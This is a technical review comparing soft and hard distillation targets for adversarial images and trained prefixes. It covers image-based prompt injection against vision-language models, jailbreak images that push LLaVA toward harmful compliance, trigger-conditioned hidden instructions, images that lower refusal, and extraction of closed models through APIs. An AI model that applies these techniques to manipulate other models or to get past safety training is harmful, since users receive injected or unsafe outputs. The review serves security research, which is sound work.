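The top choice is the same in both cases, but the prompt has made the third output eight times as likely. The possible targets give these gradients:

| Target | How often it occurs | Gradient |
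|---|---|---|
| Soft target | Always | (0.07, 0, −0.07) |
| Top-choice label | Always | (−0.03, 0.02, 0.01) |
| Sampled label, first output | 90% | (−0.03, 0.02, 0.01) |
| Sampled label, second output | 2% | (0.97, −0.98, 0.01) |
| Sampled label, third output | 8% | (0.97, 0.02, −0.99) |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the soft target raises the logit of the third output, while the top-choice target wrongly lowers it. With the top-choice target, the model without the prompt has a loss of 0.04 bits, but an image that imitated the prompt perfectly would have a loss of 0.15 bits, so training would penalise the image for imitating the prompt.

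The gradient from sampled labels is correct on average, but that average is small compared with the noise. Its squared length is 0.0098 and the variance of the noise is 0.183, so averaging about 19 draws is needed to bring the noise variance down to the same size. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.14 bits, which is the average evidence each draw provides that the prompt is present. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 therefore takes about 30 draws.

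Thirty draws is a small number for a training set of this size. If each of 52,000 questions had one such position, sampled text would contain the third output about 4,160 times with the prompt and 520 times without it. The argument that text reveals too little is therefore much stronger for top-choice decoding than for sampling.

A soft target is most useful when the prompt shifts the probabilities noticeably but rarely changes the chosen token. If the prompt only raises an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, sampled text from 52,000 questions would probably not contain that output. The soft target would include the exact change, but the gradient on the output's logit would be only −0.000009, because the objective is plain cross-entropy without a raised temperature.

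We would have to measure how often a prompt about the Eiffel Tower has such effects, and the question about the US capital may be unusually clear-cut. Many Alpaca instructions ask for longer replies, in which some tokens are nearly tied. If the prompt changed the top choice at only 1% of positions, about 39% of fifty-token replies would contain at least one change, even if the model always picked its top choice. Most of these changes might only swap near-synonyms, but they would still carry some information about the prompt.

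Nazir and colleagues reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's output probabilities, which is separate evidence that these probabilities can identify a prompt. But their model was replying to the hidden prompt itself. A distribution over the answer to an unrelated question probably contains much less information about the text before it.

### The Eiffel Tower experiment

The starting picture showed a village in France. Bailey and colleagues trained separate images from it, each with a different limit on how much any colour value could change. They tested the images on 20 new questions whose answers depend on whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Rome, and checked by hand whether each reply was consistent with the tower being in Rome.

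| Input | Replies consistent with Rome |
|---|---|
| The text prompt itself | 100% |
| Trained image, no limit | 85% |
| Trained image, 64/255 | 70% |
| Trained image, 32/255 | 40% |
| Trained image, 16/255 | 10% |
| Trained image, 8/255 | 5% |
| Trained image, 4/255 or less | 0% |
| Untrained image | 0% |

The best image led the model to draw inferences from the prompt's false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, as well as repeat it. Asked which river runs beside the tower, the model answered the Tiber, which the prompt doesn't mention. It had to combine the false location with what it had already learned about Rome, as it would if given the text prompt.

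With only 20 questions, the percentages are imprecise. The 85% is 17 replies (95% confidence interval about 62% to 97%), and the 40% is 8 replies (about 19% to 64%). Success still clearly declines as the budget tightens. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of over 80% for every type of attack and describes the changes to the images as small, but Prompt Matching passed 80% only with no limit on the changes. Even a limit of 64/255 allows each colour value to change by a quarter of its range.

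The score also doesn't measure how closely the image matched the teacher's probabilities. An image could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome while changing its other answers in ways the prompt would not. It could also match the probabilities well on Alpaca questions and still fail on the Eiffel Tower.

#### Requests to repeat the previous sentence

The training set contained the 52,000 Alpaca instructions and 3,000 copies each of ten variations on "Repeat your previous sentence". These 30,000 repeat requests made up 37% of the total.

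The argument about the US capital doesn't apply to these requests, because the teacher can repeat part of the prompt in its context and the student has no such text to repeat. The prompt's last sentence is "This is a FACT.", so a literal reply would be those four words, though the teacher might well repeat the sentence about Rome instead. Either way, the teacher's and student's replies should differ within the first few tokens, so a hard target would show the difference too.

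These ten requests are generic enough to work with any prompt, but they make it harder to attribute the result to soft targets. If the requests provided most of the useful gradient, training on decoded text might have worked nearly as well. However, learning to recite a sentence doesn't necessarily mean learning to reason from it, and the ordinary questions may have helped the image affect the model's answers more broadly. The soft targets on those questions also show where the prompt should have no effect.

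Training with soft targets and with hard targets, each with and without the repetition requests, would distinguish between these explanations. Bailey and colleagues reported only one of these four runs, the one with soft targets and the requests.

### The missing comparison

Bailey and colleagues argued for soft targets but reported no run with hard targets on the Eiffel Tower task. Their experiment therefore shows that soft targets can train an image to imitate a prompt, at least with a large budget, but not whether hard targets would have failed or by how much.

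Three other attacks used hard targets. In one, the image had to make the model reply to every question with the same sentence, which advertised a guide at a made-up web address. In another, the model had to copy the user's text into a command for sending an email. Both succeeded under much tighter budgets than Prompt Matching.

| Limit on each colour value | Fixed sentence, hard targets | Copying the user's text, hard targets | Eiffel Tower, soft targets |
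|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The tasks in this table differ too much for the results to show that hard targets work better. To produce the fixed sentence, the image only has to make the same few tokens most probable, whatever the question. To imitate the prompt, it has to change answers about the Eiffel Tower while leaving most others unchanged. The success criteria also differ, since the fixed sentence had to match exactly, while any reply consistent with Rome counted as a success.

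The copying task is a somewhat closer comparison because the correct output depends on the question. An image trained on hard targets still produced the correct output 73% of the time at 8/255. But every target text in that task fully shows the desired behaviour, so the problem that led Bailey and colleagues to choose soft targets doesn't arise.

The third attack aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests, and it exposed a weakness of using fixed text as a target. Ideally, the image would have made LLaVA behave like its underlying language model before safety training. An attacker might not have that earlier model, so Bailey and colleagues trained the image on short replies that only agree to help. The attack succeeded 92% of the time with pixel changes limited to 8/255, but only 64% with no limit. Late in training, the images often overfitted to the target text, so the model produced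 the agreeing sentence and then stopped without carrying out the request.

Using the earlier model's distributions as soft targets might have avoided this problem, because they would cover the whole reply. Longer hard targets might also have avoided it, since the problem came from text that ended too soon, but Bailey and colleagues did not test either approach.

Bailey and colleagues compared their study with six others on attacks against vision-language models, and only theirs used soft targets.

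### Later images that carry instructions

Researchers have since found several other ways to put an instruction into an image. The simplest, which needs no target distribution, is to write the instruction in the image as text. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attack that embeds adversarial text in natural images. Its success depends on how well the model reads the text. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this method in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, three open vision-language models from 2023 (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP) failed to recognise even black text on a white background.

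#### Text written to follow an instruction

Zhang and colleagues instead trained images on hard targets. They wanted an image to act like an instruction about how to answer, such as "use a positive tone" or "answer in Spanish", while the model still described the picture correctly. For each picture, ChatGPT wrote 100 questions and answered them according to the instruction. The researchers then trained the image to make the model produce those answers to 40 of the questions, and tested it on the other 60.

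The table shows how often the replies followed the instruction, first when it was given as text with the original picture and then when the trained image took its place.

| Instruction | MiniGPT-4, text / image | LLaVA, text / image | InstructBLIP, text / image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 61% / 44% | 68% / 41% | 36% / 43% |
| Answer in Spanish | 79% / 80% | 1% / 21% | 1% / 37% |
| Answer in French | 77% / 79% | 8% / 31% | 5% / 36% |
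| Add an advertisement | 36% / 51% | 9% / 33% | 1% / 49% |

The images often worked better than the text instructions, especially where the model rarely followed them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on image descriptions had suppressed some of the underlying language models' abilities and that the images recovered them. The text instructions may also have been a weak baseline, because each aim had one fixed wording, while the images were optimised on dozens of examples about the same picture.

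These results fit Bailey and colleagues' argument better than it might seem. An instruction to answer in Spanish changes nearly every word of every reply, so a single hard target reveals it. Hard targets on generic questions reveal little about a false fact concerning one building, because that fact changes very few replies.

Another option, which Bailey and colleagues had considered difficult, is to train the image on questions and answers about the prompt's claim. If ChatGPT can write 100 suitable questions and answers about a picture, it can probably write thousands about an Eiffel Tower in Rome. Training on them would put hard targets where they are informative. However, the attacker would have to think of the relevant questions in advance, whereas Prompt Matching needs only the prompt.

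Zhang and colleagues raised a different objection, that Prompt Matching can't produce outputs the model never gives in response to text. This is correct for a perfect match. If LLaVA answers in Spanish only 1% of the time when told to, an image that matches its probabilities exactly will also succeed 1% of the time. But this limit comes from the choice of teacher, not from soft targets. A more capable model with the same vocabulary could provide soft targets for replies in Spanish, and Behaviour Matching could train the image on them.

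#### A hidden instruction with a trigger

Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained images that act like a conditional instruction. Each image is meant to make the model respond normally until the user asks about a chosen topic, such as which stock to buy, and then give a recommendation the attacker wrote. The image stays in the model's context throughout the conversation, so it can influence a reply many turns later.

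The objective adds two log-probabilities, both with hard targets:

log p(normal reply | ordinary question, x) + log p(attacker's reply | conversation + trigger question, x)

Training alternated between shorter and longer conversations of up to 8 turns. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the images still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns on three open models, including Qwen3-VL. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's message appeared after the trigger question and not before.

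Prompt Matching reached only 5% at 8/255, so this result is good evidence that an image can carry a conditional instruction under a tight budget with hard targets. But the instruction was much narrower than the one about the Eiffel Tower, because the image only had to make the model answer one question, or a paraphrase of it, with a prescribed sentence. It didn't have to make the model draw conclusions from a false fact. The models were also newer, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable.

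For ordinary photographs, the normal reply was the caption the same model had written for the unaltered picture. This part of the objective is therefore distillation from the frozen model to itself, using only the text of the teacher's output. Soft targets would be natural to try here, because the full distributions would also give the probabilities that replies other than the caption should keep.

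#### Targets inside the model

The remaining two methods use targets with even more numbers than a distribution over the vocabulary. Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, replaced a steering vector with an image. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations, found by comparing examples of opposite behaviours. Adding it while the model runs makes one of the behaviours more likely, but this requires access to the model's internals each time. Phute and Balakrishnan trained an image to produce the shifted activations by itself, by minimising

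Σ λ × ‖h(x) − (h(baseline image) + v)‖²

over several layers, token positions and prompts. Here h stands for the activations, v is the steering vector for the layer and λ is the layer's weight.

They measured the result with pairs of possible answers, scoring the share of probability that went to the answer showing the behaviour. For refusal, LLaVA scored 64.3 without steering. Images trained to increase refusal raised the score to 83.1, and images trained to reduce it lowered the score to 41.7. System prompts, which are written instructions placed before the conversation, gave 82.4 and 69.8, so the prompt meant to reduce refusal slightly increased it. The images were about as effective as system prompts at increasing refusal and much more effective at reducing it, but steering vectors had a stronger effect in both directions, with scores of 93.4 and 33.4.

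The teacher here is a model with altered activations rather than one given a prompt, so the image isn't limited to behaviours that text can produce. Phute and Balakrishnan compared their images with system prompts and steering vectors, but not with images trained on the model's output, so their comparison doesn't show whether internal targets are better than soft or hard ones.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack...*, came closer to Prompt Matching. They wanted the model to answer a different question from the one the user asked. For example, when the user asks about a photograph of a street, the model should respond as if it had been asked which animal is in a picture of a sheep.

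Their loss has a term with a hard target, which is the usual −log q for the text of the desired answer. A further term compares the model's hidden states with those that the same model has when it receives the attacker's question and picture:

Σ over selected layers ‖H(user's question, x) − H(attacker's question, attacker's picture)‖²

As in Prompt Matching, the target comes from the same frozen model given a different input, but the comparison is made partway through the network instead of at the output. Yang and colleagues got the best results with the middle layers. In one version of MiniGPT-4, they chose layers 13 to 15, where changing the meaning of a question strongly affected the hidden states but rewording it did not.

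Matching hidden states in the middle of a network is stricter than matching the output distribution, since different internal states can lead to the same output. Squared distance also penalises all differences equally, including those that don't affect the reply. It resembles squared error on logits, which worked well for 100 image classes but badly for a language model's vocabulary. However, Yang and colleagues wanted images that would work on models other than the one used for training, and they argued that a loss on the output alone fits that model's peculiarities too closely.

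Their main results are consistent with this. With a budget of 16/255, their images succeeded on other models an average of 66% of the time across three sets of pictures and six target models. An earlier attack that trains only on the text of the desired answer averaged about 15%. The success rate of their images varied widely between models. Depending on the set of pictures, it was 81% to 96% on BLIP-2, an older model, but only 13% to 29% on the more recent Qwen2.5-VL.

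The attack also differs from Prompt Matching because it replaces one known question with another, while a prompt-matching image has to work with whatever the user asks. We can't attribute the difference between 66% and 15% to the hidden-state target alone, because Yang and colleagues also concentrated the changes on the most important part of each picture, penalised fine-grained noise and trained on rotated, blurred and rescaled copies. All of these could help an image work on an unfamiliar model.

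## Comparisons of soft and hard targets when only the input is trained

Bailey and colleagues left out the hard-target version of their experiment, but other researchers have run a similar comparison while working on a practical problem. People often ask a language model many questions about the same long document, and keeping that document in memory takes a lot of space. A transformer computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and uses them to retrieve information about earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The software stores these vectors in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the cache for a context of 128,000 tokens takes up 84 gigabytes.

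### A trained prefix in place of a document

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replaced the document's cache with a much smaller one, which they called a cartridge. They froze the model's weights and trained the cartridge's keys and values by gradient descent. The model uses the cartridge as it would use the cache of earlier text, although there may be no real text that produces the same vectors.

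The model wrote its own training data. Eyuboglu and colleagues gave it a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document and a generic request, such as to ask a question about the text. A second copy of the model, with the same chunk in its context, then replied. The teacher is the model with the chunk, and the student is the same model with the cartridge instead. Training minimises

Σ over positions D( model(chunk, conversation so far) ‖ model(cartridge, conversation so far) )

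This is context distillation, as in Prompt Matching, but with a cartridge instead of an image and a document instead of a prompt. Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained cartridges on the same conversations with next-token prediction, which uses each token of the text as a hard target.

| Test | Hard targets | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|
| MTOB, translation from Kalamang (chrF score) | 24.9 | 33.2 |
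| LongHealth, questions on patient records (accuracy) | 47.6% | 51.3% |

In MTOB, the model uses a grammar book to translate a language with few written sources. The chrF score measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Soft targets also gave better results on a third test, with questions about research papers.

The teacher wrote the replies, so their hard targets were samples from its own distribution. If the model sampled at a temperature of 1, the two losses have the same expected gradient on the replies and differ only in noise. (The questions are an exception, because the copy that wrote them had also seen the generic request.) Noise averages out over more examples, so in theory the gap should shrink with more training. Eyuboglu and colleagues said that hard targets might catch up with enough computation, since the cartridges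 kept improving as computation increased. For a fixed amount of computation, they found soft targets considerably more effective.

Soft targets also took little extra work in this experiment. The model already had to compute its distribution to write each reply, so the only added step was storing the highest probabilities. Discarding the rest was harmful when Anshumann and colleagues trained a small language model, but it may matter less here because a model with the relevant passage in its context is often nearly certain of the next token.

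The tests are small. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) uses the LongHealth set-up from Eyuboglu and colleagues, which has 200 questions with five options each, so a difference of 3.7 percentage points is about seven questions. Its version of MTOB has only 50 test sentences, but the difference there is 8.3 points, which is more convincing. All three tests favour soft targets.

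Choices other than the type of target also had large effects. Using five kinds of generic request instead of one raised the MTOB score from 24.1 to 32.0, almost as large a gain as the one from soft targets. On LongHealth, a cartridge that started from random numbers reached 29.9%, while one that started from the keys and values of the document's first tokens reached 55.3%. Training with next-token prediction on the document itself produced cartridges that could reproduce it almost perfectly but handled other kinds of question poorly.

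#### How far the result applies to images

The cartridges trained on hard targets were worse but still learned from the text, so Bailey and colleagues' argument that text reveals too little looks too strong for this setting. But this setting favours hard targets, because nearly every training question was about the document and the replies would have been very different without it. Most of Bailey and colleagues' questions had nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower, so soft targets could have a larger advantage in their experiment.

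A cartridge also has far more adjustable numbers than an image. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) reports that 1,000 positions take up about 141 mebibytes for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. At two bytes per number, that is about 74 million numbers, almost 500 times as many as the colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image. These numbers also enter every layer directly and have no perturbation budget. With this extra freedom, a cartridge can use more of the detail in a soft target than an image can.

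### Compressing the cache with different losses

Chari, Qin and Van Durme (2025), in *KV-DISTILL*, compared several losses for a related task. They trained small additions to the model that compress the cache of any document, so no new prefix has to be trained for each one. The frozen original model then answers questions from the compressed cache, and the teacher is the same model with the full cache. The table shows accuracy for a Llama 3 model on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear word for word in a short passage.

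| Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard targets: reconstruct the context and predict text | 79.1% |
| KL divergence from student to teacher | 82.7% |
| KL divergence from teacher to student | 83.4% |
| Weighted sum of both KL divergences | 86.0% |
| No compression | 87.6% |

All the soft-target losses beat the hard-target loss, but this comparison is less controlled than the one with cartridges. The hard-target loss trained the compressed cache partly to reproduce the original context, which is a different task from answering questions about it. Earlier compression methods used this loss, and Chari and colleagues wanted to know whether theirs was better. They didn't test hard targets sampled from the teacher.

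The direction of the KL divergence noticeably affected the results. The usual direction, from teacher to student, mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. The reverse direction mainly penalises it for giving probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, which makes its predictions more decisive. Combining the two scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the better direction alone. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained weights on a mixture of soft and hard targets, and also attributed it to more decisive predictions.

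### Questions outside the document

A soft target describes the teacher's behaviour in detail, but only on the training inputs. Eyuboglu and colleagues' results suggest that performance on other inputs can suffer. Loading a cartridge, whatever its size, lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge unrelated to the documents, from 60.0% to between 54% and 55%.

Laguna and colleagues studied this problem in September 2026. They separated two requirements for a cartridge, where q is a question and D a measure of the distance between distributions:

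for questions about the document: D( model(document, q) ‖ model(cartridge, q) )

for all other questions: D( model(q) ‖ model(cartridge, q) )

The original training covers only questions about the document. With Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, cartridges answered such questions much better than methods that delete part of the cache, but they did worse than those methods on unrelated questions. Cartridges lowered general knowledge scores, made the model worse at following instructions and led it to justify answers with invented quotations from the document. They interfered more than the full document did, although they were supposed to imitate it. Training for longer didn't help, and telling the model to ignore the document when it wasn't relevant didn't reliably help.

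Cartridges also tended to answer questions about the document even when the document didn't contain the answer. This may be because the model wrote the training questions with the relevant passage in its context, so the teacher rarely had to reply that the information was missing.

Adding general instructions to the training data largely solved the problem. For these instructions, the teacher was the model with no document. Even when they made up only 1% of the training tokens in the replies, the cartridge interfered much less with unrelated questions. Laguna and colleagues chose 5%, which did little or no harm to performance on questions about the document, although very large shares did reduce it.

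Another experiment left the cartridge unchanged and used a simple program to decide whether to load it for each question. The program compares the new question with the ten most similar training questions and loads the cartridge only if the similarity is high enough. It loaded the cartridge for over 90% of the relevant questions and under 10% of the others.

These results suggest that the general instructions in Bailey and colleagues' training set were useful even where the prompt had no effect. Laguna and colleagues needed only a small share of such examples for a cartridge, but an image might need more or fewer. Laguna and colleagues used only soft targets, so it is unclear whether hard targets on the same instructions would have protected the model's behaviour equally well.

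#### Several cartridges at once

The rest of the context matters too. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that two separately trained cartridges could together answer questions about both documents better than either cartridge alone. Hardalov and colleagues tried this with twenty cartridges, one for each patient in LongHealth.

| Training | Only the right cartridge loaded | All twenty loaded |
|---|---|---|
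| Each cartridge separately | 73.6% | 26.0% |
| Together, with up to twenty loaded in a quarter of the examples | 79.0% | 77.8% |

With all twenty separately trained cartridges loaded, the model's accuracy was below the 37.5% it achieved with no records. Each cartridge had matched its teacher well on its own, but had never been trained alongside the other nineteen. Training them together with the same teacher and loss nearly removed the problem. An image trained by Prompt Matching could have a similar weakness when the conversation contains a second image or a long system prompt, but Bailey and colleagues didn't test this.

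Hardalov and colleagues also used much less training text, typically 100 to 200 questions per document, and went through it many times. Repetition should favour soft targets, because a student that sees the same sampled reply dozens of times can memorise its accidental wording, while the full distribution also shows which other words were possible. Hardalov and colleagues didn't run a hard-target version to check this.

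### Five wrong labels in a chosen order

Prompt Matching and cartridges copy distributions that the model already produces in another context. An attacker can instead invent a target distribution, as Zhang and Wu (2019) did in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* for image classifiers with 1,000 classes. They chose five wrong labels at random and changed each photograph so that the classifier ranked those labels as its top five, in a given order.

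Their motivation was that attacks aimed at a single label could leave the correct label ranked close behind. When they gave an attack by Carlini and Wagner plenty of computing time, it always produced the chosen label, but the correct label still had an average rank of 2.6, so a system that uses the classifier's top five answers could still find it.

A hard target can specify only one label, so it can't rank five. Zhang and Wu used a list of logits instead. The first label gets 10, and each of the next four gets 0.3 less than the one before, down to 8.8 for the fifth. All other labels get logits close to zero, slightly higher if their names are similar to those of the five targets, as measured by word vectors. If the other logits were exactly zero, the five labels would have probabilities of about .33, .24, .18, .13 and .10, and the remaining 995 labels would share about 1.5%. Zhang and Wu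 cited distillation by Hinton and colleagues as the inspiration, but no teacher model produced these probabilities.

For comparison, they extended Carlini and Wagner's loss from one label to five:

Σᵢ max(0, highest logit among labels that should rank below tᵢ − logit of tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the label that should come in position i. Each term of this margin loss measures how far tᵢ scores below the highest-scoring other label, and becomes zero once tᵢ scores higher. Minimizing the loss therefore requires only that each tᵢ rank first in its position.

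Both attacks used gradient descent with nine weights on the size of the change. The small budget allowed 30 steps per weight, and the large budget allowed 1,000. The table shows averages for randomly chosen targets. The size of the change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

| Classifier and number of targets | Steps | Success, margin loss | Success, designed distribution | Size of change, margin loss | Size of change, designed distribution |
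|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, five | 30 | 29.3% | 80.7% | 7.94 | 5.13 |
| ResNet-50, five | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 2.16 | 1.35 |
| DenseNet-121, five | 30 | 73.7% | 92.7% | 7.65 | 3.57 |
| DenseNet-121, five | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| ResNet-50, one | 30 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50, one | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The designed distribution helped most when the goal was complicated and there were few steps. With 1,000 steps on ResNet-50, both losses always succeeded, but the designed distribution required smaller changes to the input, by 37% for five targets and only about 9% for one.

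The experiment does not compare soft and hard targets in the sense used so far, because the alternative was a margin loss rather than cross-entropy on a single label. Adding cross-entropy for attacks with one target would have been easy and would have shown whether spreading a little probability over the other labels helps.

#### The reversed KL divergence

Zhang and Wu also reversed the usual direction of the KL divergence, putting the attacked model's distribution q first and the target p second. The gradient is then no longer q − p. Differentiating Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ) through the softmax gives

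∂D(q‖p)/∂zᵢ = qᵢ × ( log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − D(q‖p) )

The factor qᵢ makes the gradient small for any label to which the model assigns low probability, including the ones the attacker wants. Suppose there are two labels, and the model gives the correct one probability 0.999 and the wrong one 0.001, while the target gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The gradient on the correct label's logit is 0.989 with the usual direction of the divergence but 0.011 with the reverse direction. The reverse gradient is so small because the logarithm and the divergence in it almost cancel.

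An optimiser that rescales small gradients can still make progress, and the attack clearly worked. But the earlier arguments about the gradient q − p don't explain its success, and the usual direction might have done better in the first few steps.

### When the target asks for too much

In *QuadAttacK*, Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) criticised the method that Wu had helped to develop, arguing that a designed distribution is "sufficient, but not necessary" for the attacker's goal. Putting k labels in order at the top of a list of 1,000 requires 999 inequalities between pairs of logits, which many different distributions satisfy. The designed distribution replaces these with 999 exact differences between logits, including differences among labels whose order the attacker doesn't care about.

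The attack succeeds once the targets are in the right order, so it doesn't have to match the distribution exactly. Optimizing for an exact match can still push gradient descent in the wrong direction. For example, when an image already has three targets in the right order, the loss can disturb that order while correcting an irrelevant probability. Paniagua and colleagues showed that the margin loss has the same weakness.

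QuadAttacK instead works with the inequalities directly. A classifier's logits are a linear function of its final feature vector, so each inequality is also linear in that vector. At every step, a standard solver finds the closest feature vector that satisfies all 999 inequalities, and backpropagation then changes the pixels to move the image's feature vector toward it. This is still a kind of matching, but the target changes with the image and is always the nearest feature vector that satisfies the inequalities.

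The next table shows average success rates with nine weights on the size of the change. Each weight had 30 steps when there were five targets and 60 when there were ten. ViT-B is a transformer image classifier.

| Classifier and number of targets | Designed distribution | QuadAttacK |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, five | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-50, ten | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| ViT-B, five | 45.8% | 75.3% |
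| ViT-B, ten | 6.9% | 98.0% |

(The designed distribution did better here with five targets than in 2019, probably in part because Paniagua and colleagues added a few warm-up steps that improved every method.)

With a single weight and 60 steps, the designed distribution had a 10.0% success rate for ten targets on ResNet-50, compared with 99.8% for QuadAttacK. With more than ten targets, the designed distribution often failed completely, while QuadAttacK reached 94.0% for fifteen targets and 25.5% for twenty. The two methods performed almost equally for a single target.

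The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the surplus demands may not be the only cause. QuadAttacK also measures distance in the feature vector instead of the output, which changes the path gradient descent takes.

The shape of the designed distribution may be another cause. With ten targets and Zhang and Wu's settings, the first two labels get probabilities of about .27 and .20, and the last two about .025 and .018. Swapping the first two increases the KL divergence by 0.03 bits, but swapping the last two increases it by less than 0.003 bits. With twenty targets, swapping the last two adds about 0.0001 bits. The training signal for ordering the end of the list is therefore weak, although a single mistake there makes the whole attack fail. The two handwritten 2s led to the same problem, and a higher temperature or a different set of logits might have reduced it here too.

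### Known and invented distributions

The model may also be unable to produce a designed distribution. ViT-B computes its 1,000 logits from a feature vector of 768 numbers, so it can't produce most combinations of the 999 differences between logits for any image. ResNet-50's feature vector has 2,048 numbers, so it doesn't have this limit, but the designed distribution still failed with ten targets. The limit may worsen the results for ViT-B, but it can't be the main explanation for both models.

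When the same model produced the target, at least one final vector that gives that target must exist. For a cartridge, we also know a complete solution, since the document's full cache would match a teacher that had read the whole document, but we don't know how small the cartridge can be and still match the teacher. For an image that imitates a prompt, we know only that the right final vectors exist, since text produced them. There may be no image that makes the model produce all of them, and a perturbation budget rules out many images.

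Zhang and Wu's tests also suggest that targets are easier to reach when they are closer to the model's original output. On ResNet-50, they compared the five incorrect labels that scored highest on the original photograph with the five that scored lowest. With the small budget, the designed distribution succeeded 99.9% of the time on the highest-scoring labels and 68.6% on the lowest-scoring ones. Success with the margin loss fell from 93% to 13.4%, so the difficulty depends mainly on the target labels, whichever loss the attacker uses.

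Another difference is that the ratios between a teacher's probabilities reflect what it has learned, while those between Zhang and Wu's targets reflect only the order of the labels and a step size they chose by experiment. The word similarities add some information about the other labels, but the paper reports no run without them, so it doesn't show whether they helped.

When the goal is imitation, every probability in the soft target matters, so QuadAttacK's objection is weak. It applies when the attacker wants only one sentence or a particular ranking. In that case, a loss that stops changing the image once the output is right constrains the image less. Cross-entropy on a hard target doesn't stop at that point either, because it keeps raising the target's probability towards 1.

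### Prompts that leave traces in the probabilities

Bailey and colleagues' argument holds only if a prompt affects the probabilities in ways that the text doesn't show. Nazir and colleagues found evidence for this at a single position, where they recovered far more hidden prompts from the distribution than they could have from the first token alone.

For whole replies, the comparison is less clear. Telling two million equally likely prompts apart takes only 21 bits, and a reply of a few dozen words can contain more than that, especially if it restates the question. Nazir and colleagues recovered more prompts when they also used distributions from later positions, but each later distribution depends on the words before it, so it also reveals some of the text. To measure what the probabilities add, we would need to train a second network on the text of the same replies.

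Someone who sees only text can also estimate the distribution over the first word by requesting many replies and counting how often each first word appears. Later positions are harder to estimate because sampled replies soon diverge, and their next words are then no longer drawn from the same distribution. A fair test would therefore have to state how many replies the text-only method may request.

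A simpler measurement for Prompt Matching needs no second network. Anyone with white-box access can run the frozen model on ordinary questions with and without the prompt and calculate the KL divergence at each position. The average, in bits, is the evidence for the prompt that one sampled token provides. If it were 0.01 bits, a 50-token reply would provide half a bit, and about nine replies would be enough for odds of 20 to 1. All 52,000 replies would provide 26,000 bits, which would make text a noisy but usable training signal. If the average were a thousand times smaller, all the replies would provide only 26 bits, enough to detect the prompt but probably far too little to train an image to imitate it.

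## What access to probabilities means for attack and defence

In Prompt Matching, the same frozen model provides both the target distributions and the gradient for changing the image. An attacker without white-box access may be able to get the distributions but not the gradient.

Hard targets can come from a person or any model that follows the prompt, while soft targets must come from a model that shares the student's vocabulary and whose probabilities the attacker can read. To optimise an image, the attacker also needs to know how the attacked model's output responds to changes in the input. An attacker can therefore get good soft targets from an open model and still have no efficient way to fit an image to a closed one.

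| Access to the attacked model | Targets an optimised input can match | Cost of each training step |
|---|---|---|
| Logits and gradients | Soft targets, hard targets and hidden states | One pass forwards and one backwards |
| Probabilities without gradients | Hard targets, and soft targets over the outputs whose probabilities are visible | Many queries to estimate one gradient |
| Text or labels only | Hard targets, and soft targets only through repeated sampling | Often many queries to replace one probability |

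In model extraction, an attacker copies a closed model by training a student on its answers. The attacker owns the student and can compute all its gradients, so the closed model's interface limits only the kind of target the student can train on.

### Copying a model from its answers

Extraction is easiest when the interface returns precise probabilities. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked online services that returned a confidence value with each label. For a two-class logistic regression, each probability gives one equation for the unknown weights, as in Behrens and Zdeborová's linear model. With d weights and a constant, d + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover the whole model. The attackers used 650 queries, which cost seven cents, to copy a digit classifier they had trained on Amazon's service. The table shows the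 average number of queries for several kinds of model.

| Model copied | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, more classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

The last row understates the difference, because the copy made from labels agreed with the original network on 99.2% of test inputs, compared with over 99.9% for the copy made from probabilities. For the two-class models, a more efficient method needed an average of 827 labels to make a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs.

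Rounding the probabilities gave the services little protection. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack against models with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than the attack that used only labels.

Solving equations isn't practical for large networks, so attackers usually train a student on the model's answers instead. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a student that reached 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries with soft labels, against 93.9% for the model it copied. The method did better with soft labels than with hard ones, but five earlier methods, also given soft labels and 5,000 queries, reached only 10.7% to 13.4%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Image generators trained with so few queries produced little more than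 noise. Good query images therefore mattered more here than the form of the answers.

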